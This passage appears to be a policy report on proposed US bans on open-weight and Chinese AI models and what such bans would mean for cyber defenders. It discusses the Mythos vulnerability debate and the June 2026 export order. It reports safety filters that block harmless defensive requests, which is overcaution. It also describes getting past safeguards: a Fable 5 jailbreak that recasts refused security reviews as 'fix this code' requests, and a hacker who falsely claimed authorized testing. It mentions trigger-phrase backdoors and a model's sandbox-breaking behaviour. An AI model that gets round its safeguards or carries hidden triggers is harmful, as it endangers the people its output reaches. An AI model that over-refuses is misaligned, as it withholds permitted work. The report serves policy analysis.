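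Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that customers will keep paying for the best model if it is worth the price, and that switching to a free one is ordinary competition. This overlooks that a cheap imitation can make it unprofitable to develop something customers value, which is one reason governments grant patents. Stout's better evidence is Linux, which reproduced many functions of Windows and became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business. Unlike AI models, however, Linux did not need a new training run every few months to stay competitive.

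A ban would take away access that researchers need to study how a model works internally. They record the numbers passing through its layers, change some of them and see how the answers change. A hosted service, even a cheaper one, normally returns only the answers. Researchers who have a fixed copy can also repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has retired the model, though they cannot repeat its training without the data and code. A closed developer could let outside researchers study its weights, but it would decide whom to admit.

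People with sensitive data also have reasons to run a model themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the important uses of open models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that, in a test of decisions about cancer treatment, Z.ai's GLM-5 cost $2.07 to run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $38.60 and did no better than cheaper models. A hospital with enough hardware could run GLM-5 without sending patient records to anyone. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out that small open models can also run inside a vehicle or a rescue drone, where even a short delay or a lost connection could be dangerous.

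Some of the demand comes from price rather than privacy. The delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese open models for routine analysis because they are much cheaper, according to Fortune (2026).

### What a ban on Chinese models would add

A ban on only Chinese models would leave open models from American developers available. The arguments about price, research and private data would still apply, but the better the American models are, the weaker those arguments would be. Amazon's Ergo scored 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so startups would lose some quality but would not have to return to closed models. Switching would be harder for companies that have already fine-tuned a Chinese model.

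The price of American open models also matters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. A fairer comparison for this kind of ban would be between DeepSeek and a cheap American open model.

Some objections apply only to a ban on Chinese models. American startups would lose tools that their foreign competitors could still use, as the July 22 letter points out. Researchers would also find it harder to study Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to all of them would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A research exemption would solve much of this problem and help officials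 get the independent evidence they need about the models they want to ban.

The argument about influence applies differently to each kind of ban, and it is a strong objection to a ban on publication. Techdirt (2026) expects an open model to become basic infrastructure for new software, as Linux did for the internet. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing weights, people elsewhere who wanted an open model would have to choose a non-American one, probably Chinese.

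A US ban on using Chinese models would not directly change what people use in Brazil or Indonesia. Brookings compares such a ban to the US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese cars spread faster elsewhere. The comparison supports the point about prices better than the one about American influence abroad, because Chinese car makers might have done well abroad without the tariffs, and American AI companies already lead in the most capable models.

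Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, thinks restrictions could strengthen American open models. In a July letter, he proposes banning government contractors from using Chinese models, partly to show developers that demand exists for American alternatives. He also wants the government to support an American open ecosystem. Government contracts could help pay for one, though a protected market might also reduce the pressure on American developers to match Chinese prices.

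Washington can also lose influence by restricting closed models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, a group of senators warned in August that unpredictable limits on American models would lead customers to choose Chinese ones. They noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the US government suspended Anthropic's newest models in June. They did not name the laboratory, but it was probably Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 the same month, so the suspension may explain only part of the rise.

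### Unfair competition and hidden flaws

Supporters of restrictions reply that Chinese models are cheap because their developers did not pay the full cost of making them. Stout cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Techdirt reasonably doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, which had been available for only a few weeks. But Moonshot could have used older Claude models.

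If the accusation is true, Anthropic has a legitimate complaint against Moonshot. But most American companies that use Kimi K3 had no part in the alleged fraud. Stout would prefer that developers of closed models detect and block the accounts, since they can see payments and usage patterns. Neither blocking accounts nor banning use of the resulting model would undo past distillation.

The other accusation is subsidy. A company that sells abroad below cost to ruin its competitors normally has to raise prices later to recover its losses. Stout doubts that a developer could raise prices after giving its model away. However, a developer could attract customers with free models and then keep its newer ones private. Alibaba, for example, kept its newest flagship Qwen model private, though perhaps because of Beijing's proposed export limits. The old weights would remain available and limit how much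 Alibaba could charge. A government might also accept permanent losses in return for influence.

Even a large subsidy would not explain the whole price difference. An American cloud company that hosts Kimi K3 pays for its own chips and electricity, so its low price mostly reflects the cost of running the model. Its customers avoid most of the cost of developing it.

Lambert and Xu argue that openness makes AI safer because many people can look for flaws. This is less true of weights than of software, because nobody can find a flaw by reading the numbers that make up a model. A developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and testers who never tried that phrase might miss it. Without the training data, they could not look for the examples that produced the behavior.

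Closed models reveal even less, so this risk is not a general reason to prefer them. But an American company is easier to sue or prosecute than one in China, and a customer may reasonably take that into account. The risk supports keeping untrusted models away from power stations and military systems, but it gives little reason to forbid a student to use one for translation.

### Who profits from each position

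Most of the companies that signed the July 24 letter would benefit from more open models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* observes that all of them either make open models or sell something people use with them. Nvidia sells the chips, Dell sells the computers, and Y Combinator invests in startups that need cheap AI. Lambert's publication, Interconnects, also signed the letter, as did the Linux Foundation, which published Nagle's account of the OpenRouter study, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

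OpenAI is a less obvious signatory because it mainly sells closed models. Days before OpenAI signed, Axios reported that the company was warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may not want the government deciding which models companies can offer. The company had recently had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

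OpenAI and Anthropic also have a reason to favor restrictions. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public in July, and Axios noted that cheap open models could reduce their profit margins. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban, and acknowledged that one would protect American AI companies from competition.

Techdirt accuses Amodei of seeking protection in other ways. It argues that if safety tests catch dangerous models regardless of how they were trained, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. Techdirt overlooks Amodei's other reason for a crackdown, which is to keep China's government from catching up. He says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones despite the limits on chips, though he does not think it can make them as good. Techdirt also warns that only large companies could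 afford mandatory tests. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, which would spare most startups but not a small company that built a very capable model.

A claim that serves a company's commercial interest is worth checking, but it may still be true. Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The signatories conceded that modified versions of a published model are difficult to trace or reverse.

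## The argument that a ban would leave defenders ignorant

The July 24 letter, in the copy Microsoft published, also argues that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Brian Williamson, a technology-policy consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, assumes that capable attackers will eventually have such models regardless of the law, so his main concern is whether defenders have them too.

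Some opponents of a ban go further and say that defenders would no longer know what they were up against. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Defenders learn what a technology can do largely by using it.
2. A ban takes the technology away from people who obey the law, as nearly all defenders do.
3. Criminals and foreign states keep using it.
4. Defenders therefore underestimate the threat.
5. Because they underestimate it, they prepare too little.

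A ban on open models would mostly bind people who obey the law, and criminals would still have closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a not very skilled hacker in Ethiopia who attacked at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was doing an authorized test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one rule violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

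The claim that defenders learn by using the technology has good support from practitioners. Saxe wants security engineers, hobbyists and students to have the best models, and points out that an earlier generation of students and professors did the basic work on fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs until it crashes. The fourth step is the doubtful one, because people who cannot use a model may still find out what it does.

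### Awareness and access

Awareness is what defenders know about what attackers could do with a technology. Access is whether defenders can use the technology themselves.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to a small group of partners but published test results for everyone. Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. A hospital's head of security could conclude from those figures, without having used the model, that attacks were about to get worse.

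It is probably more common to have access to a model without knowing what it can do. The staff of an office that uses a Chinese model to translate contracts may never find out that the model can also probe computer networks.

A ban directly removes access to open models, but it reduces defenders' awareness only to the extent that they learn things from those models that they could not learn another way.

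### What defenders learn from open models

The argument is clearest for independent testing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best. Fixed weights also make tests repeatable. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which used hosted models, acknowledges that changes to those services limit how exactly anyone can repeat its experiments.

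Government testers run into a similar problem. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the testers could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

Open models also let a security team rehearse an attack by running a model against a copy of its own network to see how far the model gets and which alarms go off. No public report can supply that information, and such reports are least useful for unusual software. Schneier explains in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that language models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems run on software that the models have seldom seen.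 A hospital can therefore learn very little about its infusion pumps from Anthropic's results on Firefox. Somebody who has the pump's software would have to test it.

A third use is building defensive tools. Defenders can fine-tune an open model on their own records, or generate sample attacks with it and train a detector to recognize them. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that IBM trained a family of security models with 4 to 20 billion parameters that matched or beat much larger ones on several benchmarks. The largest IBM model ranked first and the smallest second at matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to the type of weakness behind them. AISLE sells a specialized security system, so it has a reason to highlight this result. A ban limited to the most capable models would also not cover models this small.

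Finally, open models let outsiders check public claims for themselves. Outsiders did this within days of the Mythos announcement, and the dispute that followed shows that people can learn a lot from such checks but can also easily misread them.

### Fort's experiment with the Mythos bugs

Anthropic had showcased several flaws that Mythos found in old, heavily reviewed software. One, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, could give an outsider full control of a computer that shares files over a network. Another was a 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD.

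AISLE, which also finds software flaws with AI, tried much cheaper models on the same flaws. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company cut the faulty function out of the FreeBSD code and gave it to eight models, most of them open-weight. The company told the models that the function handled data from the network and that the sender controlled the length of one field. Each model got a single request, with no tools and no way to run code. All eight found that the data could overflow the space reserved for it. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

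The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because a model had to notice what happens when a very large number wraps around to a small one. The prompt included an instruction to consider this. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole flaw. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B declared the code safe.

Critics first objected that Fort's team had given the models isolated code. Finding one bad function among thousands of files is most of the work, and the team had already done it. A commenter on the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. The code-scanning company Semgrep then ran a fairer test. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that Semgrep gave five models the entire file and eight attempts at each of two flaws. Three were leading closed models,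 and Semgrep counted the other two, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, as open. None fully identified either flaw, though they came closer when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function.

False alarms were the other big objection. A reader gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the small models, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would have had the same perfect score on the faulty code.

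In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a former penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems) adds that Fort's models described how an attack might work but never built one. The essay also notes that AISLE has a business reason to call Mythos overrated, and that Schneier, who cited the experiment as evidence of hype, advises the company.

Fort had stated most of these limits himself. He called the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search, and he published the full transcripts, so critics could read the hints in his prompts.

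Fort answered the objection about isolated code with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. A simple scanner gives a cheap model every file in a codebase, one at a time. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then tries over several rounds to reject its own false alarms. Given the complete 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs and never reported it in the repaired version. Qwen3 32B found the flaw in only one of three runs.

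AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of possible flaws remained after the automatic checks, and the team examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one new bug, and the project's security team began investigating a memory flaw about 26 years old. The model requests for all this work cost less than $100, excluding staff time.

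The second experiment is much better evidence that cheap models can find real flaws without hand-picked code. However, the scanner's instructions were tuned to one family of programming errors, and Fort does not say that it found the OpenBSD flaw. More important for the debate about a ban, the model that scanned FreeBSD was GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model that OpenAI sells by the request. Open models also found the 26-year-old OpenBSD flaw, but only after AISLE gave them the file that contained it. FreeBSD's maintainers could have run the same cheap closed model on their own code, so they probably either didn't know it was worth trying or didn't have the time.

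### Judging a closed model from outside

Lambert argued in Interconnects, the week Anthropic announced Mythos, that strong open models help outsiders judge a closed one. He wrote that depending on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure was "not a tenable equilibrium".

An open model shows defenders the minimum that attackers can do. If a model that anyone can download finds a flaw, defenders have to assume that attackers can find it too, whatever Anthropic says about its own model. Defenders learn much less when an open model fails, because the failure doesn't show how much more Anthropic's closed model can do.

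Comparisons can also show where a closed model is no better than an open one. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* compares how well models find flaws that let a user open someone else's records by changing an identification number. An open-weight model found more of these flaws than Mythos did, with a smaller share of false alarms, for $4.29 a run. Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method, and Mythos had been set to look for many other kinds of flaws at the same time, so the result is narrow. It could still help a company decide which model to use to check its own website.

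Open models can give people a reason to underestimate the threat, which is the mistake that opponents of a ban say it would cause. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, reported that all eight of Fort's models "discovered the same issue" as Mythos, without mentioning that AISLE had picked out the code for them. As a reader pointed out, he also counted a post by Hugging Face's chief executive about the same experiment as separate evidence. Newport concluded that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. Later tests suggest otherwise. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that on the 41 Chrome flaws where Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two.

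Lambert conceded that hacking might be the point at which publishing a strong enough model becomes "morally grey", and he did not know how much important software its owners could fix while Mythos was private. He also estimated that open models take 6 to 18 months to match a closed one. An open model released that much later comes too late to help outsiders judge the closed one when it is new, but it does show them quite exactly what attackers who download it can do.

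### What defenders could still find out under a ban

Defenders would still learn a great deal from hosted models under a ban on open weights. For *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc Security used two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, to look for flaws like the ones Mythos had found. It concluded that these abilities were already publicly available and that defenders should prepare for that. The ban would not have prevented this work, though either model's provider could have.

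Government evaluators inform people too. The UK's AI Security Institute audited Mythos while it was closed to the public, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The institute and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, publicly warned organizations that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. An American ban would not stop British officials or foreign researchers from testing models and publishing what they find.

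Most hospitals have probably never tested a model's hacking skills and never will. They rely on security companies, researchers and government agencies to run these tests and share the results. So a ban would reduce hospitals' awareness mainly by hindering a fairly small number of specialists, many of whom could keep working if the law exempted them.

But published reports only partly substitute for trying a model. Developers choose which results to publish. Schneier complained that Anthropic had not said how often Mythos raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output, so outsiders could not tell whether the published examples were typical. Government agencies have less reason to exaggerate, but they test only some models and cannot test every hospital's network. Defenders who rely on reports would know that attacks are getting better, but might not know which of their own systems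 would fail first.

Under a ban, most defenders would therefore probably have less detailed knowledge and get it later, so "ignorant" is too strong a word for them.

The awareness argument is even weaker in public health. A laboratory would gain little from confirming for itself that a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, because it would still have to wait for a vaccine. That delay is why Amodei doubts that openness favors defenders in biology.

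### Knowing about a flaw and fixing it

Even well-informed defenders may not be able to act. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 to be real. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes had been made. Some reports were probably recent, so the number of fixes has likely risen since. Anthropic blamed the backlog on a shortage of people to check the findings.

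Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that when vulnerabilities become cheap to find, the bottleneck moves to handling the reports. Someone has to confirm each one, judge how serious it is, and write, test and release a fix. When Anthropic scanned Firefox with Opus 4.6, it sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports costs between $5,600 and $56,000, if an expert spends half an hour to two hours on each at $100 to $250 an hour. Volunteers often do this work.

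Mozilla later released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 bugs Mythos had identified. Mozilla had engineers, automated testing and an established process for releasing updates. A small project that received a similar list might have fixed far fewer bugs, even though it knew just as much about its flaws.

This weakens the argument that awareness leads to preparation. If defenders mainly lack staff, losing some awareness changes little. But a shortage of staff strengthens the case for access. Pesoli and colleagues expect models to make it cheaper to reproduce a flaw, write a test for it and draft a fix. They warn that maintainers who cannot afford to run such tools will have to deal with a growing number of reports from people who can. These maintainers already know about the threat and need help with the work.

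### Attackers learn too

Open models also show attackers what is possible. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a mathematical game. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and then wait for users to install it. A better model speeds up both sides, but the attacker still has fewer steps. In the game, giving the model to the defender first helps the defender, but giving it to both sides at the same time does not help and can leave the defender worse off.

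The numbers behind this result are weak because Landolt and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate how likely each step is to succeed. The game also assumes that the developer decides when attackers get the new model. That would not hold for a US ban on a published Chinese model, because foreign attackers would already have the weights. If American defenders had nothing better, the ban would give attackers the head start. But the best closed models are stronger than the open ones, so defenders who can use a closed model for security work would still be ahead.

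*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how quickly attackers and defenders find an equally good substitute when a developer keeps its model private. If a group's members find one at a rate λ, the share that has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey assumes a baseline rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so after one year about 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders have a substitute. Publishing the weights gives everyone the model, which raises the share with access at that point by 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.

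Commey warns that this isn't enough to justify publishing. Amateur criminals usually have no substitute for the model, so they gain the most from publication. If they do enough damage, keeping the model private is better, even though it holds defenders back more than spies. The two rates are also assumptions that nobody has measured. The calculation is based only on who has the technology, and a defender who has it without knowing what it can do gains much less than the calculation suggests.

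### Whether small early harms would be warning enough

Defenders can also learn from being attacked. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that governments would much rather react to disasters than prepare for them. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, after which everyone will panic and ban them. He is neutral about open weights and would rather wait for that reaction than spend political effort on a ban now. He also counts on closed models to give about six months' warning of what open ones will do.

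Alexander accepts that waiting is riskier with biological weapons but thinks it would still work. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks he looked at is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a government to act as soon as someone kills two people with AI's help.

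If he is right, the first serious attacks would soon end the ignorance that opponents of a ban fear. His view also weakens the case for banning models in advance. But defenders would have to notice that AI was involved. Investigators do not always find out which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all, and people learn less from an attack that looks ordinary.

Alexander himself raises the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI may go from doubling the effectiveness of an attack to multiplying it by a thousand before anyone attempts one. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

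The best measurements of how fast AI is improving are for hacking. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models have exceeded that projection. During Alexander's six months of warning, the tasks would become about 1.7 times as long at the slower rate and 2.4 times as long at the faster rate.

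Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, which would take three and a half years at 4.7 months each. That might be enough time for a warning if skill at biological attacks grew smoothly and at the same rate as skill at hacking, but nobody has shown that it does. Warning also depends on how often people attempt attacks. Criminals attack computers every day, so small harms should come early and often, and Alexander's argument is fairly convincing there. In biology, three and a half years could pass without a single attempt. A government that waits also cannot recall models that have already been published, so it would need other defenses ready.

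### A worked example

A ban could reduce the number of attackers and still leave people worse off, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose 100 attackers use open models and 60% of organizations are prepared for them. Multiplying the number of attackers by the unprepared share gives a rough measure of exposure: 100 × 0.4 = 40.

Now suppose a ban stops 30 attackers but also halves the share of prepared organizations, to 30%. Exposure rises from 40 to 70 × 0.7 = 49. The ban would then reduce exposure only if fewer than about 57 attackers remained (40 ÷ 0.7).

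| Invented case | Attackers | Organizations prepared | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Ban, preparation falls by half | 70 | 30% | 49 |
| Ban, preparation falls slightly | 70 | 50% | 35 |
| Stricter ban, preparation falls by half | 50 | 30% | 35 |

The result depends mostly on how far preparation falls. With 70 attackers left, the ban helps as long as more than about 43% of organizations stay prepared. Opponents would need evidence of a large drop, but none of the studies of Mythos or Kimi K3 measured one. Hosted models and public reports are reasons to expect a smaller drop. Supporters have no measurement of how many attackers a ban would stop, either.

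The calculation assumes all attackers do equal damage, which probably overstates the ban's benefit. Suppose 40 of the 100 attackers are amateurs who do one unit of damage each, 60 are skilled and do three each, and the ban stops only 30 amateurs. That removes 30% of the attackers but cuts potential damage by only 14%, from 220 units to 190. The ban would then help only if more than about 54% of organizations stayed prepared.

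Other omitted factors favor the ban. Organizations can benefit from someone else's work without understanding the threat. If Mozilla repairs Firefox, every hospital that installs the update is safer, even if it has never heard of Mythos. So the share of protected organizations could hold up even if awareness fell sharply, as long as the maintainers of widely used software kept good tools.

The example also leaves out time. A ban might stop some attackers in its first week, but defenders would lose knowledge gradually over years, as security staff train on older models and researchers move to other subjects. A short ban on one especially dangerous model could therefore reduce exposure even if a permanent ban on all open models would increase it.

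## What happened in 2026 when defenders lost access to models

The United States has not banned open-weight models, so nobody has been able to measure how a ban would affect defenders. Two episodes from the summer of 2026 come closest to a test, but in both, defenders lost access to closed models. In June, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from everyone for almost three weeks. In July, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, and the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

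### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests related to hacking, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to some members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for vetted defenders. Glasswing had started in April with about 50 organizations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had just announced about 150 more.

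Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that its researchers had found in Fable 5. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's "is informed" letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models unless Commerce granted a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone that night, including American defenders.

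The government gave more than one reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials who spoke to reporters emphasized the jailbreak more. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their claim that it opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to a separate suspicion that a China-linked organization had gained access to Mythos.

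The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave the company no details and that it never refused to fix anything. IAPP relays a senior White House official's statement to Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Krikorian points out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Sacks's account and Anthropic's cannot both be true and that no public evidence shows which one is.

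### What the jailbreak did

The most detailed independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had privately shown her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

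Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could send the same request to learn where the flaws are. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that the method did not unlock Mythos's unusual ability to find, on its own, several flaws and combine them into an attack.

Anthropic then checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

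If these results are right, the jailbreak added very little risk, and the official claim that it unlocked the full abilities of Mythos is wrong. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic chose. The administration reportedly responded to Moussouris by calling her a "radical Democrat", which does not rebut her technical account. The evidence also covers only the jailbreak, and Fable 5's safeguards would be irrelevant if someone linked to China did have access to Mythos itself.

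In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted.

### The security leaders' letter

In a letter on June 14, security leaders asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized the letter. News reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept adding their names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* counted 54 when the letter appeared, and Reuters counted more than 80 the same day. Kahn reported about 100 on June 15, SC Media reported 126 a little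 later, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 on June 16.

The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said defenders were already using other models for similar work, and that taking the best models away from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly.

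Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, objected that these statements contradict each other. If other models are about as good, defenders lose little by switching to them. If Mythos is much better, the government has more reason to worry about who uses it. Korman also noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only through Glasswing.

Test results suggest that the size of the loss depended on the task. Krikorian cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, the version before Mythos 5, in three. But on real flaws in Chrome, Mythos built working exploits far more often than GPT-5.5. A company that wanted help repairing its code could probably have replaced Fable 5 with another model that week without much trouble. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think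 Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which also finds and patches vulnerabilities. But a team that needed to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw had no equally good substitute for Mythos.

It is less clear how much Glasswing members lost. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, which should have included Mythos Preview. But Defense One (2026) relays a report, based on an unnamed official, that the National Security Agency's red teams lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. If the report is accurate, an order meant to protect national security took Mythos away from teams that attack the government's own systems to find weaknesses before adversaries do.

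### What the suspension cost defenders

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push people toward less transparent workarounds. She also said it would cut short a period in which companies were learning what the models could do for security. But nobody appears to have published measurements of the suspension's effect on patching or attacks.

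The suspension was short, so any effect would be hard to detect. Commerce restored approved organizations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26, after two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had assessed the risk of the models being diverted and found the safeguards adequate. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

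According to Anthropic's figures from before the order, the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or roughly 1,250 a week. At that rate, if they had found nothing during the two-week suspension, they would have fallen about 2,500 flaws behind. The real number was probably smaller, because they had other models to work with.

Even a delay of that size might not have changed how many flaws anyone repaired, because open-source maintainers already had a long backlog. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, points to the same backlog but argues that the order took a useful tool from people who badly needed it. That is a good argument if the model writes fixes, but if it mainly finds flaws, a two-week pause probably did little harm, given the backlog.

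The stricter filter that Anthropic added to get the controls lifted may have hurt defenders more than the suspension did. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Flagged requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Moussouris had written in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would weaken the model for defense. She was right that it would weaken the model, but if the 99% figure holds up, she was wrong that the behavior couldn't be fixed. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds that the organizations that most need help are the most affected, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos.

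This burden later eased. In early tests, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests than the model before it, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as strong. If so, much of what the earlier filters blocked was harmless, and developers can reduce the burden on defenders without helping attackers.

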